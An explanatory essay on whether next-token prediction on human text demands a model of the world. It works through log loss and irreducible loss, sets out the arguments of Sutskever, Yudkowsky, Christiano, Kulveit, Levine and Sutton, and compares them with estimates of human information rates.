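# Why predicting human text may require less than modelling the world

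## What predicting text, imitating a writer and modelling the world each require

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. Researchers disagree about what a program must learn to predict text well. On one view, what people write depends on what happened around them, so a program cannot become very good at predicting their words without modelling the events behind them. On another view, writers leave out nearly everything in the world and describe the rest at a level that suits human readers, so their words are far easier to predict than the world itself.

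A weather forecaster might study satellite pictures, pressure charts and the output of an atmospheric simulation, then write, "Cloud thickening from the west overnight, with rain by morning." The sentence comes from a person with training, favourite phrases and a deadline, and it leaves out almost everything about the atmosphere it describes. A program trained on thousands of these bulletins could learn the favourite phrases, something of how forecasters get from a chart to a sentence, and perhaps even how rain fronts move. People disagree about how much of this a program needs to learn to predict text well, and how much trained programs in fact learn.

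### Next-token prediction and log loss

Developers call the training task next-token prediction. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One of the small open models examined in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and its tokens average a little under five characters in English web text. The next word may depend on something much earlier in the text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A reader who remembered only the last few words would have forgotten the bar and might think "three course menu" a natural continuation.

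The usual training score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, while natural logarithms, which many papers use, give it in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose the bulletin has reached "with" and the next word is "rain". The loss is 1 bit if the model gave "rain" a probability of 0.5, 2 bits if it gave 0.25, and one more bit for each further halving. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.015 bits. At zero it is infinite, so a model that minimises log loss should never give zero probability to anything the writer might write. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss a little at a time.

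The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. As *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) sets out, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If "rain" had a probability of 0.5 and "by", coming after it, had 0.25, then the pair had a probability of 0.125 and a loss of 3 bits. The total loss is also roughly the number of bits needed to store the text with a code built on the model's predictions. Scheibner and colleagues interpret the loss this way, and they trace the training objective back to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with human subjects to measure how predictable English is. Shannon's estimate was about 1 bit per letter, compared with 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were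 equally likely, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) takes this estimate as its starting point.

### The part of the loss that no predictor can remove

Some of the loss has nothing to do with the quality of the model. Suppose that after a certain opening the forecaster writes "wet" half the time, "cloudy" a quarter of the time and "dry" a quarter of the time. A predictor with exactly those probabilities pays, on average, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits for this word. Nothing that works from the same opening can do better. A predictor that has "wet" and "dry" the wrong way round pays 1.75 bits. The first 1.5 bits are irreducible loss and the other 0.25 are excess. In general, if p is the writer's true distribution over next tokens and q is the model's,

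average log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the writer's choice, and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. The divergence is zero only when q and p are the same. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states in a theorem, more parameters and more data reduce the divergence but not the entropy.

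A model's misunderstandings add to its excess loss. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with an old test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Language models from around 2016 were split roughly evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators, which gives a loss of about one bit, all of it excess. Arora and Goyal calculate from published scaling laws, which relate loss to size, that increasing both parameters and data tenfold cuts the excess roughly in half. They also point out that nobody can tell from the text alone how much of a model's loss is excess, because that requires knowing what people would have written.

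Estimates of the floor are therefore rough. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026 and allows a range from 0.260 to 0.334. A byte is one character in plain English text, so 0.317 nats per byte is about 0.46 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's figure.

"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading word, because the floor depends on the predictor's input. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text keeps falling as models read more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off (though it does seem to level off for poems). A predictor that also had the satellite picture would give the forecaster's "rain" a probability close to one. A predictor that had only last week's bulletins would give it a probability of about one half, and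 all the loss from that uncertainty counts as irreducible. So a model can have no excess loss on weather bulletins and still be a poor guide to the weather.

The definition also ignores how much computation a prediction takes, so text can have zero irreducible loss and still be hard to predict. A document might print a complete simulation program, then a table of starting pressures, then the program's output. The earlier text fully determines the output, so the irreducible loss on the output is zero, but to reach zero a model would have to run the simulation or find an equivalent shortcut. How much ordinary text is like this matters a good deal to the dispute.

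### Three jobs that are easy to run together

Someone might ask a program to assign probabilities to a weather forecaster's next words, to write a bulletin that could pass for the forecaster's, or to predict whether it will rain. A program that does one of these tasks well may do another badly.

Passing as the forecaster is the least demanding task, at least if the judge reads one bulletin at a time. A program with a dozen stock bulletins for each season would pass on most days. It would fail as a predictor because it gives probability zero to every bulletin outside its stock, so the first unexpected phrase would result in an infinite loss. Prediction requires putting probability on the words this forecaster will choose this evening. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) bases his case for the first view on the gap between producing human-sounding words and predicting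 a particular person's words.

Predicting the weather is a different task again. Suppose the forecaster, out of caution, overstates the chance of rain before public holidays. A program that predicts the weather should correct for this bias, but one that predicts the bulletins should reproduce it. Log loss penalises the second program if it predicts the accurate chance of rain when the bulletin gives a higher one.

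Prediction and imitation are different tasks, but a good predictor can also imitate through sampling. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Each token then appears with its probability under the model, and a whole text appears with the product of its tokens' probabilities. If those probabilities match the forecaster's own frequencies, the sampled bulletins follow the same distribution as the real ones, and no statistical test can tell them apart. Researchers use the term "demonstrator" for a person whose recorded behaviour a system learns to reproduce. In this report, an imitator is a system trained only to match the distribution of its demonstrators' outputs, which is a stricter standard than fooling a casual reader.

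Arora and Goyal use a standard inequality to show how excess loss limits the difference between a model's predictions and a human writer's. If the excess at some point in a text is ε nats, the probabilities that the model and the writer give to any set of next words differ by at most √(2ε). An excess of 0.005 nats therefore caps the difference at ten percentage points. But excess adds up along a text, just as loss does. Over a hundred tokens, 0.005 nats each makes 0.5 nats, and the cap is then 1, the largest difference possible, so a model can be very close to a writer at each word and still differ widely over a page.

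Calibration is a further condition. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities produced by 45 public models and never lowered the log loss by more than 0.34%. This suggests that the models were well calibrated, though the corrections may have missed some errors. They add that calibration alone is easy to achieve. A program that ignored the context and always gave every word a probability equal to its overall frequency in English would be perfectly calibrated, but sampling from it would produce incoherent text.

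The person running the program can also make it depart from the learned probabilities by changing a setting called the sampling temperature. At a temperature of one, the program follows those probabilities, and at lower temperatures it picks the most likely tokens more often. The forecaster writes "rain" on 60% of doubtful evenings, but a program imitating the forecaster at a very low temperature would write it on all of them.

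### Judgement text and outcome text

The bulletin is judgement text, which records what a person thought. The next day's log at the weather station, "4.2 mm by 09:00", is outcome text, which records what happened. Match scores, laboratory measurements and the printed results of calculations are also outcome text. Log loss scores both kinds in the same way, but a model needs the forecaster's view of the atmosphere, including any mistakes, to predict the bulletin, and some understanding of the rain itself to predict the log entry before anything in the text reveals it. Yudkowsky bases much of his argument on outcome text, such as the results section of a scientific paper or a news story about the events of a particular day.

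The distinction is not always sharp. A newspaper report of a storm contains measured wind speeds but also reflects the reporter's idea of what readers want to know. Predicting outcome text also doesn't always require a model to represent the outcome's causes. A diary's daily mentions of the weather, for example, may be fairly predictable from the season and the diarist's habits.

### What counts as a world model

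In the full sense of the term, a world model is a system's internal representation of the state of something outside the text and of how that state changes, which the system can use to answer questions that the training text did not. Usage varies a lot. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that the term often means a program that generates video or 3D scenes in computer vision, and warns that papers can report strong progress under one meaning that is little evidence of progress under another. For language models, most of the confusion comes from using the term in both a weak and a strong sense.

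In the weak sense it is enough that the network represents some state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this an exact form. Let α be the process that turns the world into text, and let f₁ be the first part of the network's computation, which turns the text into activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). Let φ be a simplified description of the world, such as whether a front is approaching. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g, for instance a linear one, with

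φ(world) = g(f₁(α(world))).

This means an investigator can recover the description from the activations using a simple function g. The function has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the description itself. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude other trivial cases. An equally simple function must not recover the description directly from the input. Raw counts of which words occur together, for example, are enough to roughly match capitals to countries. The description also should not be a simple function of the output, since the task would then nearly force the network to represent it. And to show that the network uses the representation, an experimenter should be able to alter it and change the output to match.

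One of their examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero, and positive text when they held it at one. This is a world model in the weak sense, but it models the reviewer's mood and need not contain anything about the product. The bulletins are ambiguous in the same way, because a unit that tracks "this forecaster expects rain" could pass the test as well as a unit that tracks rain.

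In the strong sense, a world model must capture dynamics. *Agentic World Modeling* describes the core of this as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. A model of the atmosphere would have to predict what happens to tomorrow's rain if the front stalls over the hills, including in cases that no bulletin ever described. Li and colleagues deliberately leave dynamics out of their definition. They also refuse to infer a model from performance alone, since a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and few people would say that the table had a model of the game. The difference between the senses also matters in practice. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that text-trained networks represent such things as game positions and map coordinates, but often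 prove fragile when researchers change the structure of the problem.

### Base models, and where the positions part

The discussion so far concerns base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Assistants also go through post-training, in which developers train a base model further on chosen examples, human ratings or rewards that a program can check. A reward for a correct proof does not depend on how a human would have written the proof. An argument about what imitation can achieve therefore applies directly to base models, but for assistants it must also account for post-training.

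Yudkowsky argues that human text is the trace of whatever caused it, so a predictor can keep lowering its loss only by modelling those causes. In a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the roboticist Sergey Levine argues that text is already abstracted into the things people care about, while a camera pointed out of a window records everything from pedestrians to ice particles in the clouds. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) takes a position between these two. It treats language as a compressed interface to the world's dynamics, from which a model can recover abstract and causal relations better than precise quantities or perceptual detail.

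All three can accept the mathematics of log loss, but they disagree about how often a model can predict a description without representing the thing described, and about whether trained networks represent the world or what people say about it. They also disagree about whether language models succeeded before video and robot models because text is easier to predict, and about whether a system that learns by imitation can surpass its demonstrators.

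## The case that predicting text demands a model of the world

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it built the first GPT models. Greenberg (2022), in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, asked him how prediction relates to understanding, and he gave the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is the name. A system that guesses words very well should guess this one well too, perhaps narrowing it down to two or three people. Sutskever thinks nobody can do this "without really going deep into the meaning of the novel".

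Suppose the novel has eight suspects. A program that has followed the grammar but not the plot can predict that a name comes next, but it gives each suspect a probability of one in eight, for a loss of 3 bits. A program that has correctly narrowed the suspects to two has a loss of 1 bit. The 2-bit difference is tiny compared with the loss on the whole novel, but grammar alone won't produce it. The program has to use the clues or the habits of crime writers, who seldom pick the obvious suspect. Because it could rely on those habits instead of the clues, a good guess at the name isn't conclusive evidence that it followed the plot.

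Sutskever told Greenberg that "understanding" is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network guesses the next word. He agreed when Greenberg suggested that prediction "operationalizes" understanding, meaning that it gives developers something to measure and improve. He nevertheless used the word "understanding" himself in a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023).

### Text as a projection of the world

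In March 2023 Sutskever told Patel that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He reasoned that a lower log loss means compressing text into a shorter code, which a program can do only by finding regularities. Many of these exist because of regularities in the world, including in the people who write. He accepted that a language model learns statistics, but argued that compressing them well requires working out what produces them. From enough human text, he said, a network could deduce that people have thoughts, feelings and ideas.

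He gave a similar account that month to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, in a conversation that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4's launch. In the transcript, Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and holds that more accurate prediction gives the network a higher-resolution picture of that world. For example, networks that have only read text can report that red is closer to orange than to blue. He thinks that a network picks up visual information from text slowly, but can make up for this by reading trillions of words, while a person hears perhaps a billion in a lifetime. He therefore doubts that there is a sharp line between what text can and cannot teach.

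The colour example is good evidence that text contains information about things outside it. It is weaker evidence of a world model in the strong sense, because people write about which colours resemble each other, and a network could learn these resemblances without learning anything about how light or paint behaves.

Patel interviewed Sutskever again in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he was much less impressed with the results. He said models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He described a model that fixes a programming bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

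None of this contradicts the detective novel example, which is about a system that predicts well enough. But it is a reason not to assume that existing models are such systems, since a network that had modelled the reality behind the text should perform better when a problem changes. The evidence is not clear-cut, though, because the models he was complaining about had also gone through post-training, and one explanation he suggested was that this had made them too narrowly focused.

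### Yudkowsky's cases

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, starts from Sutskever's idea and adds several cases in which a text is harder to predict than it was to write.

The cleanest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes themselves, such as "1387, 19, 73". Whoever wrote that line picked 19 and 73 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with a pencil. A program predicting the line sees 1387 first and has to find 19. If the smaller prime always comes first, the product determines both, so the irreducible loss on the two primes is zero. But with primes of 300 digits each, nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product, and a program that can't do it will incur a loss of nearly a thousand bits on the first prime. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to factor the product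 of large primes. He uses the case to show that a predictor may need more ability than the writer had.

Hash functions work the same way. A hash function scrambles a piece of text into a short code that is easy to compute and, if the function is good, practically impossible to reverse. If a web page lists each code before the text that produced it, the text is nearly impossible to predict, even though the page was easy to write.

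Yudkowsky compares this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The producer has an advantage over a predictor because it starts the line itself, so it can pick a word, compute its code and print the code first. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a producer that had to continue someone else's text would face an even harder task than a predictor. He didn't say why, but the hash list suggests a reason. A predictor given an unfamiliar code can spread its probability over many words and get a poor score, while the producer has to come up with a word that fits.

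Yudkowsky also gives a non-mathematical example. Someone asks you to make up random words, and you say, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." You can't get this wrong, because any sounds would have done. Suppose a mind hears the first three words, has perhaps read your entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its prediction loss on that word would be about 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 for a program that treated it as five random letters. It would take extraordinary ability to predict the word this well, though you needed almost none to produce it. Yudkowsky says explicitly that GPTs were not at this level.

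Yudkowsky's cases also include text that reports outcomes. Scientists write the results section after running the experiment, and reporters write the story after the event. A predictor has only the earlier text, such as the methods section, so predicting the results well could require forecasting that no human can do. There is a limit to how much forecasting can improve its predictions, because earlier text only partly determines most results.

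Other documents took their authors hours or days to write, and a rap battle can take a person an hour. A network predicts each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers with a fixed amount of computation, which Yudkowsky puts at around 200 serial steps for GPT-4. Its task is easier in some ways, since it sees the author's finished words up to that point and never has to choose between drafts. But it has to anticipate in one pass a rhyme that the author may have found only after trying a dozen others.

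Predicting human text also requires predicting human mistakes. If a pupil believes that 7 × 8 is 54, a program predicting the pupil's homework has to give 54 for that problem and correct answers elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares such a program to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors they will make and performs those errors on stage. Her performance doesn't reveal how error-prone she is herself. By the same reasoning, a model that writes like a mediocre student may be more capable than its output suggests, though the output alone can't establish this.

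Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the network simply becomes a copy of the writer and then speaks as the writer would. People can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without behaving like flint, and working out exactly who is speaking seems to him harder than speaking. Christiano agrees that this idea is probably a bad description of how GPTs work, but he suspects that much of their ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning.

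### The upper bound in *Simulators*

Yudkowsky's cases mostly compare a predictor with one writer at a time. The pseudonymous writer janus had already made a broader claim in *Simulators*, an essay that the blog Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022. Janus argued that the upper bound on what a system can learn from a set of records is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", or roughly everything the records together imply about what follows from what. The most capable person in the dataset does not set that bound.

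Suppose one weather forecaster works on the coast and another works a hundred miles inland, and neither reads the other's bulletins. A program trained on both sets of bulletins could learn how long rain takes to travel inland and use the coastal bulletin to predict the inland one. Neither forecaster needs to have known or recorded this fact about the weather, which can be learned only from the two sets of bulletins together.

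The claim is about an upper bound, and janus adds that extracting the knowledge may not be trivial. A critic of the essay pointed out that a network could in principle predict its training text perfectly by simulating the whole Earth, but that this would take enormous computation and that nothing close to it happens inside GPT-4. The two forecasters are a much easier case, because the delay is a simple pattern that recurs in thousands of bulletins.

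### What follows about human level

The argument implies that training does not stop rewarding ability at human level. A person who tried to predict the training text would have some excess loss, just as a model does, and on the list of primes it would be very large. A network that exactly matched the person's probabilities would have the same excess, and training would still reward any change that reduced it. Suppose the best human readers of the detective novel give the culprit a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. A network that moved from 50% to 80% would cut this to 0.32 bits, and the reduction would count as much as an equal reduction on spelling.

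This requires only that, somewhere in the training text, the earlier words determine more about the later ones than people can work out. The list of primes meets this condition. But people can already predict a record of fair coin tosses as well as anything can, so training on one cannot reward better prediction.

Training rewards the ability to predict text, which is not always the ability to do what the text describes. A commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on human chess games, with all computer games removed. Training would push it to predict what Magnus Carlsen would play, including his mistakes, and titotal expected the chess program Stockfish to beat it easily. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that the order of a text matters. If the records name the winner before listing the moves, someone can start a game with a statement that White wins, and a good enough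 predictor must then supply moves that fit. Shlomi thought this could produce superhuman play, while titotal thought it would still be pattern matching on human games. The training signal alone does not settle whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates.

A later comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, has room above human level. That makes the conclusion rather weak, but many people had denied it. One commenter described skilled Google engineers who thought that even huge networks must stop at human level because "the internet itself is human-level intelligence". They changed their minds when they heard the hash example. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, makes the same argument against a human ceiling, and its author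 admits to having been confused about the point for a long time.

### Is the task harder than being human?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also makes a stronger claim, which drew most of the criticism. Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. He inferred that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

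Christiano agreed that GPTs probably think in ways very unlike humans and would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he didn't find the comparison of difficulty very meaningful. A network can keep improving at prediction more or less indefinitely, and GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit, so what matters is the loss a network actually reaches. Christiano thought reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than reaching human-level performance on the human task. He thought the human task, which he identified with genetic fitness, was probably harder even if both were taken to near perfection.

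He illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone trains a program on the game and it wins 33% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random. We can't infer anything about this program from the difficulty of perfect play, and the same is true of a language model that fills in plausible digits after a product of two large primes.

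One commenter saw no reason to think that existing architectures could get close to perfect prediction, particularly at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of training text, and argued that anyone who wants people to worry about such a predictor has to show that it is plausible. Another suspected that networks would memorise the very hard sequences and use their capacity on the far more numerous easier ones. These objections don't change the conclusion about the training signal, but they do show that a particular network need not model the world just because a perfect predictor would. A network with some excess loss may not have learned exactly those parts of the task that require a world model.

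Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, called it a type error to compare the GPT task with "being human", because being human is not a task with a fixed difficulty. He argued that human brains also try to minimise errors in predicting their sensory input, and that without a limit on performance this is about as hard as predicting the internet. His example was a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle. To make sense of what was on the screen, the friend's brain needed a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions, filtered through detectors and computers.

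A fair comparison has to specify a level of performance for each task. Predicting the signals from your retina well enough to live a normal life is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but that comparison is not very informative. Kulveit saw no obvious way to rank the tasks if the levels are "live a normal life" and "predict text as well as GPT-4", since people would fail at GPT-4's task and GPT-4 would fail at theirs.

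Kulveit also went through the individual cases. People sometimes try to predict lottery numbers, but trying doesn't make them good at it. A mind with limited resources would devote very little of them to predicting a string of made-up words. Some human errors are systematic, and the simplest way to predict these is often to reproduce the process that causes them. The rest are random, and predicting them would be much like predicting the lottery. This weakens the comparison with the actress, because a network that predicts the pupil's 54 by running the pupil's own faulty method has not shown that it knows the answer is 56.

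Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering the argument that a system trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text and has no reason to learn abilities that humans lack. He agreed that it would be false to say that GPTs' task is harder in principle than humans' if both had to perform perfectly, but did not think he had said so. By "harder than being an actual human" he meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the GPT task. Kulveit accepted that there is no ceiling at human level but still objected to the reasoning. A later commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made a related complaint that the title is a claim about what GPTs are, while the arguments concern only their training task.

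The comparison with brains also gives Sutskever's side some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory of predictive coding, which holds that a brain learns a world model by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If the theory is right, at least one kind of system has learned to model the world through prediction alone. The essay calls the parallel with language models very close but not exact, and Kulveit attributed the difference to architecture, limits on computation, and data. The data differ because language models predict what people chose to write down rather than signals from the senses.

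## The case that human text is an easier target than the world

Levine explained the argument to Patel using the example of a camera pointed out of a window. Someone who wanted to predict everything the camera will record could study the psychology of crowds and become very good at predicting the pedestrians. They could also study water molecules and ice particles to become very good at predicting the clouds, but they could spend decades on this and never get to the pedestrians. A learner that reads text doesn't face the same problem, because text has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about".

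A photograph used to train one well-known image recogniser contains about 1.2 million bits, according to Zheng and Meister (2024) in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, while saying which of 1,000 categories it belongs to takes only 10. Much of the 1.2 million is redundant. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that a language model compressed pieces of such photographs to 43% of their original size, but that would still leave about 500,000 bits. Most of the log loss of a network that predicts pixels therefore comes from details such as fur, gravel and shadow. The caption "a dog on a beach" has 16 characters, or about 16 bits at Shannon's rate of one bit per character, and nearly all of them concern what a person would notice.

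In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (June 2025), Levine suggests that language models get their abilities by observing the human mind and copying its functions. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People had to learn from experience how to divide a street scene into cars, clouds and pedestrians, and on this account the network copies the result without discovering how they learned it. Levine thinks this is why models that predict video have so far achieved less. One might instead guess that minds learn in much the same way as language models, because next-token prediction is a simple method that yields some of the mind's abilities, and scientists tend to trust theories that are both simple and powerful, such as Hooke's law for springs.

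The copying hypothesis is about what happens inside networks. Yudkowsky rejects something close to it, and Christiano partly accepts it. The window argument does not depend on it, because writers' choices about what to mention make text easier to predict even if a network doesn't copy the reasoning behind those choices.

Levine thinks a goal can also act as a filter, as text does. A robot with a job to do has a reason to attend to some things and ignore others. He points to experiments in which people fail to see things right in front of them that are irrelevant to their goal. Someone who spends a year watching assorted sport can study the right things if they know from the start that they will be playing tennis, but they will have wasted much of the year if they only find out at the end.

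### From the street to the sentence

Suppose someone looks out of Levine's window for a minute and then says, "The traffic's bad by the bridge." Researchers have made rough numerical estimates for several of the steps that lead from the scene in the street to those words.

Zheng and Meister calculate that a single cone, one of the cells in the eye that detect light, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and that the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The retina then compresses the signal, and the million fibres leaving the eye can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. These figures describe how much information the cells transmit or could transmit, not how much of it the person uses.

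Attention then discards most of the signal. At a party, the ear processes many sounds in parallel, but we follow one conversation, and Zheng and Meister note that the brain selects the speaker before dividing the sound into words. Competitions give a rough measure of what gets through. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 bits per second. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards takes in about 18 bits per second. These rates include only what a person could use or recall afterwards, so they exclude anything that registers briefly and fades.

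The person at the window also has to sort what they see into named things. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, and the listener supplies the rest from memory. Zheng and Meister report that people in object recognition experiments reach 30 to 50 bits per second over half a second. This is faster than the memory champions, but still a tiny fraction of the rate at which information enters the eye.

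Finally, *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages it compared. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, and multiplying this by the number of syllables per second gives nearly the same total for each language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. The figure leaves out tone of voice, emotion and the speaker's identity, but it is too high as a measure of the words alone because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. Zheng and Meister get about 13 bits per second for spoken English, using a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute and Shannon's one bit per character.

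They calculate their best-known figure, 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general, in a similar way. A fast typist hits 10 keys a second, and each key carries about one bit. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter by saying that the typist could type around 1,000, or 2¹⁰, different things in the next second. The calculation ignores how hard and how long the typist presses each key, since neither affects the task. The sentence about the traffic has 31 characters, so it contains about 31 bits. In the minute before it, the cones of one eye could have transmitted nearly 100 billion bits.

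The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told Zimmer (2024), though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The omission matters much less for predicting text than for making a robot imitate the way people move, because almost nothing about how a writer keeps their balance gets into what they write.

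### What one judgement can cost

Predicting human text may also take less computation than predicting the world. The weather forecaster who wrote "rain by morning" had some charts and perhaps half an hour, and the forecaster's brain computed the judgement from those charts in that time. A program that carried out the same computation on the same charts would reach the same judgement. Reproducing the judgement therefore need not take more computation than the forecaster's brain used, even though predicting the rain itself might take a supercomputer.

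Suppose a writer's judgement is j = f(x), where x is everything the writer had to go on and f is what the writer's brain did with it. Getting from x to j then takes no more computation than f does, however complex the subject is. An economist's opinion about next year's inflation, for example, is the product of one brain, even though inflation depends on millions of people, most of whom the economist knows nothing about. People also reuse conclusions that others have already worked out, which can reduce the computation further.

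Writers also have a limited amount of information to draw on. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second continuously for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already received about a million gigabytes through the eyes, but that includes far more than the child could take in and remember, which is what Zheng and Meister count. The smaller figure may be too low if people learn a lot from things they never consciously notice, although Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how that would work.

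The limit on computation is high, however. Zheng and Meister put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at about 10¹⁴, and neurons in the cortex typically fire a few times a second. That makes several hundred trillion synaptic events per second, and the forecaster had half an hour. A network that gets one forward pass per token could easily do less computation than this. The argument shows only that reproducing a judgement can take much less computation than reproducing the thing it is about.

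The bound also holds only for a predictor that has the information the writer had, so it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's list of primes. It may not help at all with text that records outcomes. For example, the "4.2 mm" in the weather station's log didn't come from the forecaster's brain, and copying the station keeper's brain wouldn't produce it either.

### Saying and happening

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), makes a sharper distinction than Levine. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel of language models, "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people." He said language models can predict only what a person would say, whereas a world model would let you predict what will happen.

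Patel objected that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say next, and it will give a prediction. Sutton replied that the model will answer the question but has no prediction "in the substantive sense", because it won't be surprised if the user says something else and won't change as a result. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is exactly this process of guessing and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

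Sutton's objection combines two complaints. The first is that a deployed model stops learning, so events cannot correct it. This is a real difference from animals, but it doesn't tell us what the network learned in training, when every badly predicted token changed its parameters. The second complaint, which is stronger, concerns what training rewards. Sutton says that language models have no ground truth. In training they do have one, which is what the writer wrote, but for judgement text this is a truth about the writer. Nothing in the bulletins corrects the forecaster's habit of exaggerating the chance of rain before holidays.

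Sutton separates what people say from what happens too sharply. Training text includes records of what happened, such as weather logs, and people's predictions of what will happen. When a forecaster says what a front will do if it stalls over the hills, a program that predicts the forecaster's words well has to produce the same prediction, right or wrong. Researchers can test whether language models can go beyond this and predict events themselves.

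Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, which he sees as working out consequences, something like planning. But he says the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. A system could therefore be very good at olympiad problems and still lack a world model in his sense.

### Few bits can take a lot of work

The low rates do not show that human text is easy to predict, because the number of bits in an answer is no guide to the work needed to find it. For example, a chess player choosing among about 32 legal moves conveys at most about 5 bits, but may have spent ten minutes analysing the position. A program may have to do much of the same analysis to predict the move.

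Behaviour that conveys only 10 bits per second may still take a lot of neural machinery to produce. Zheng and Meister say it is unexplained why such slow behaviour involves so many neurons. They mention a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions, and an image recogniser with 650,000. A fruit fly lives its whole life with fewer than 200,000, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. They speculate that the extra neurons let people switch rapidly between thousands of small tasks (making tea involves 45). If they are right, a writer's slow output depends on a lot of flexible control, and a predictor of that output may need some of it too.

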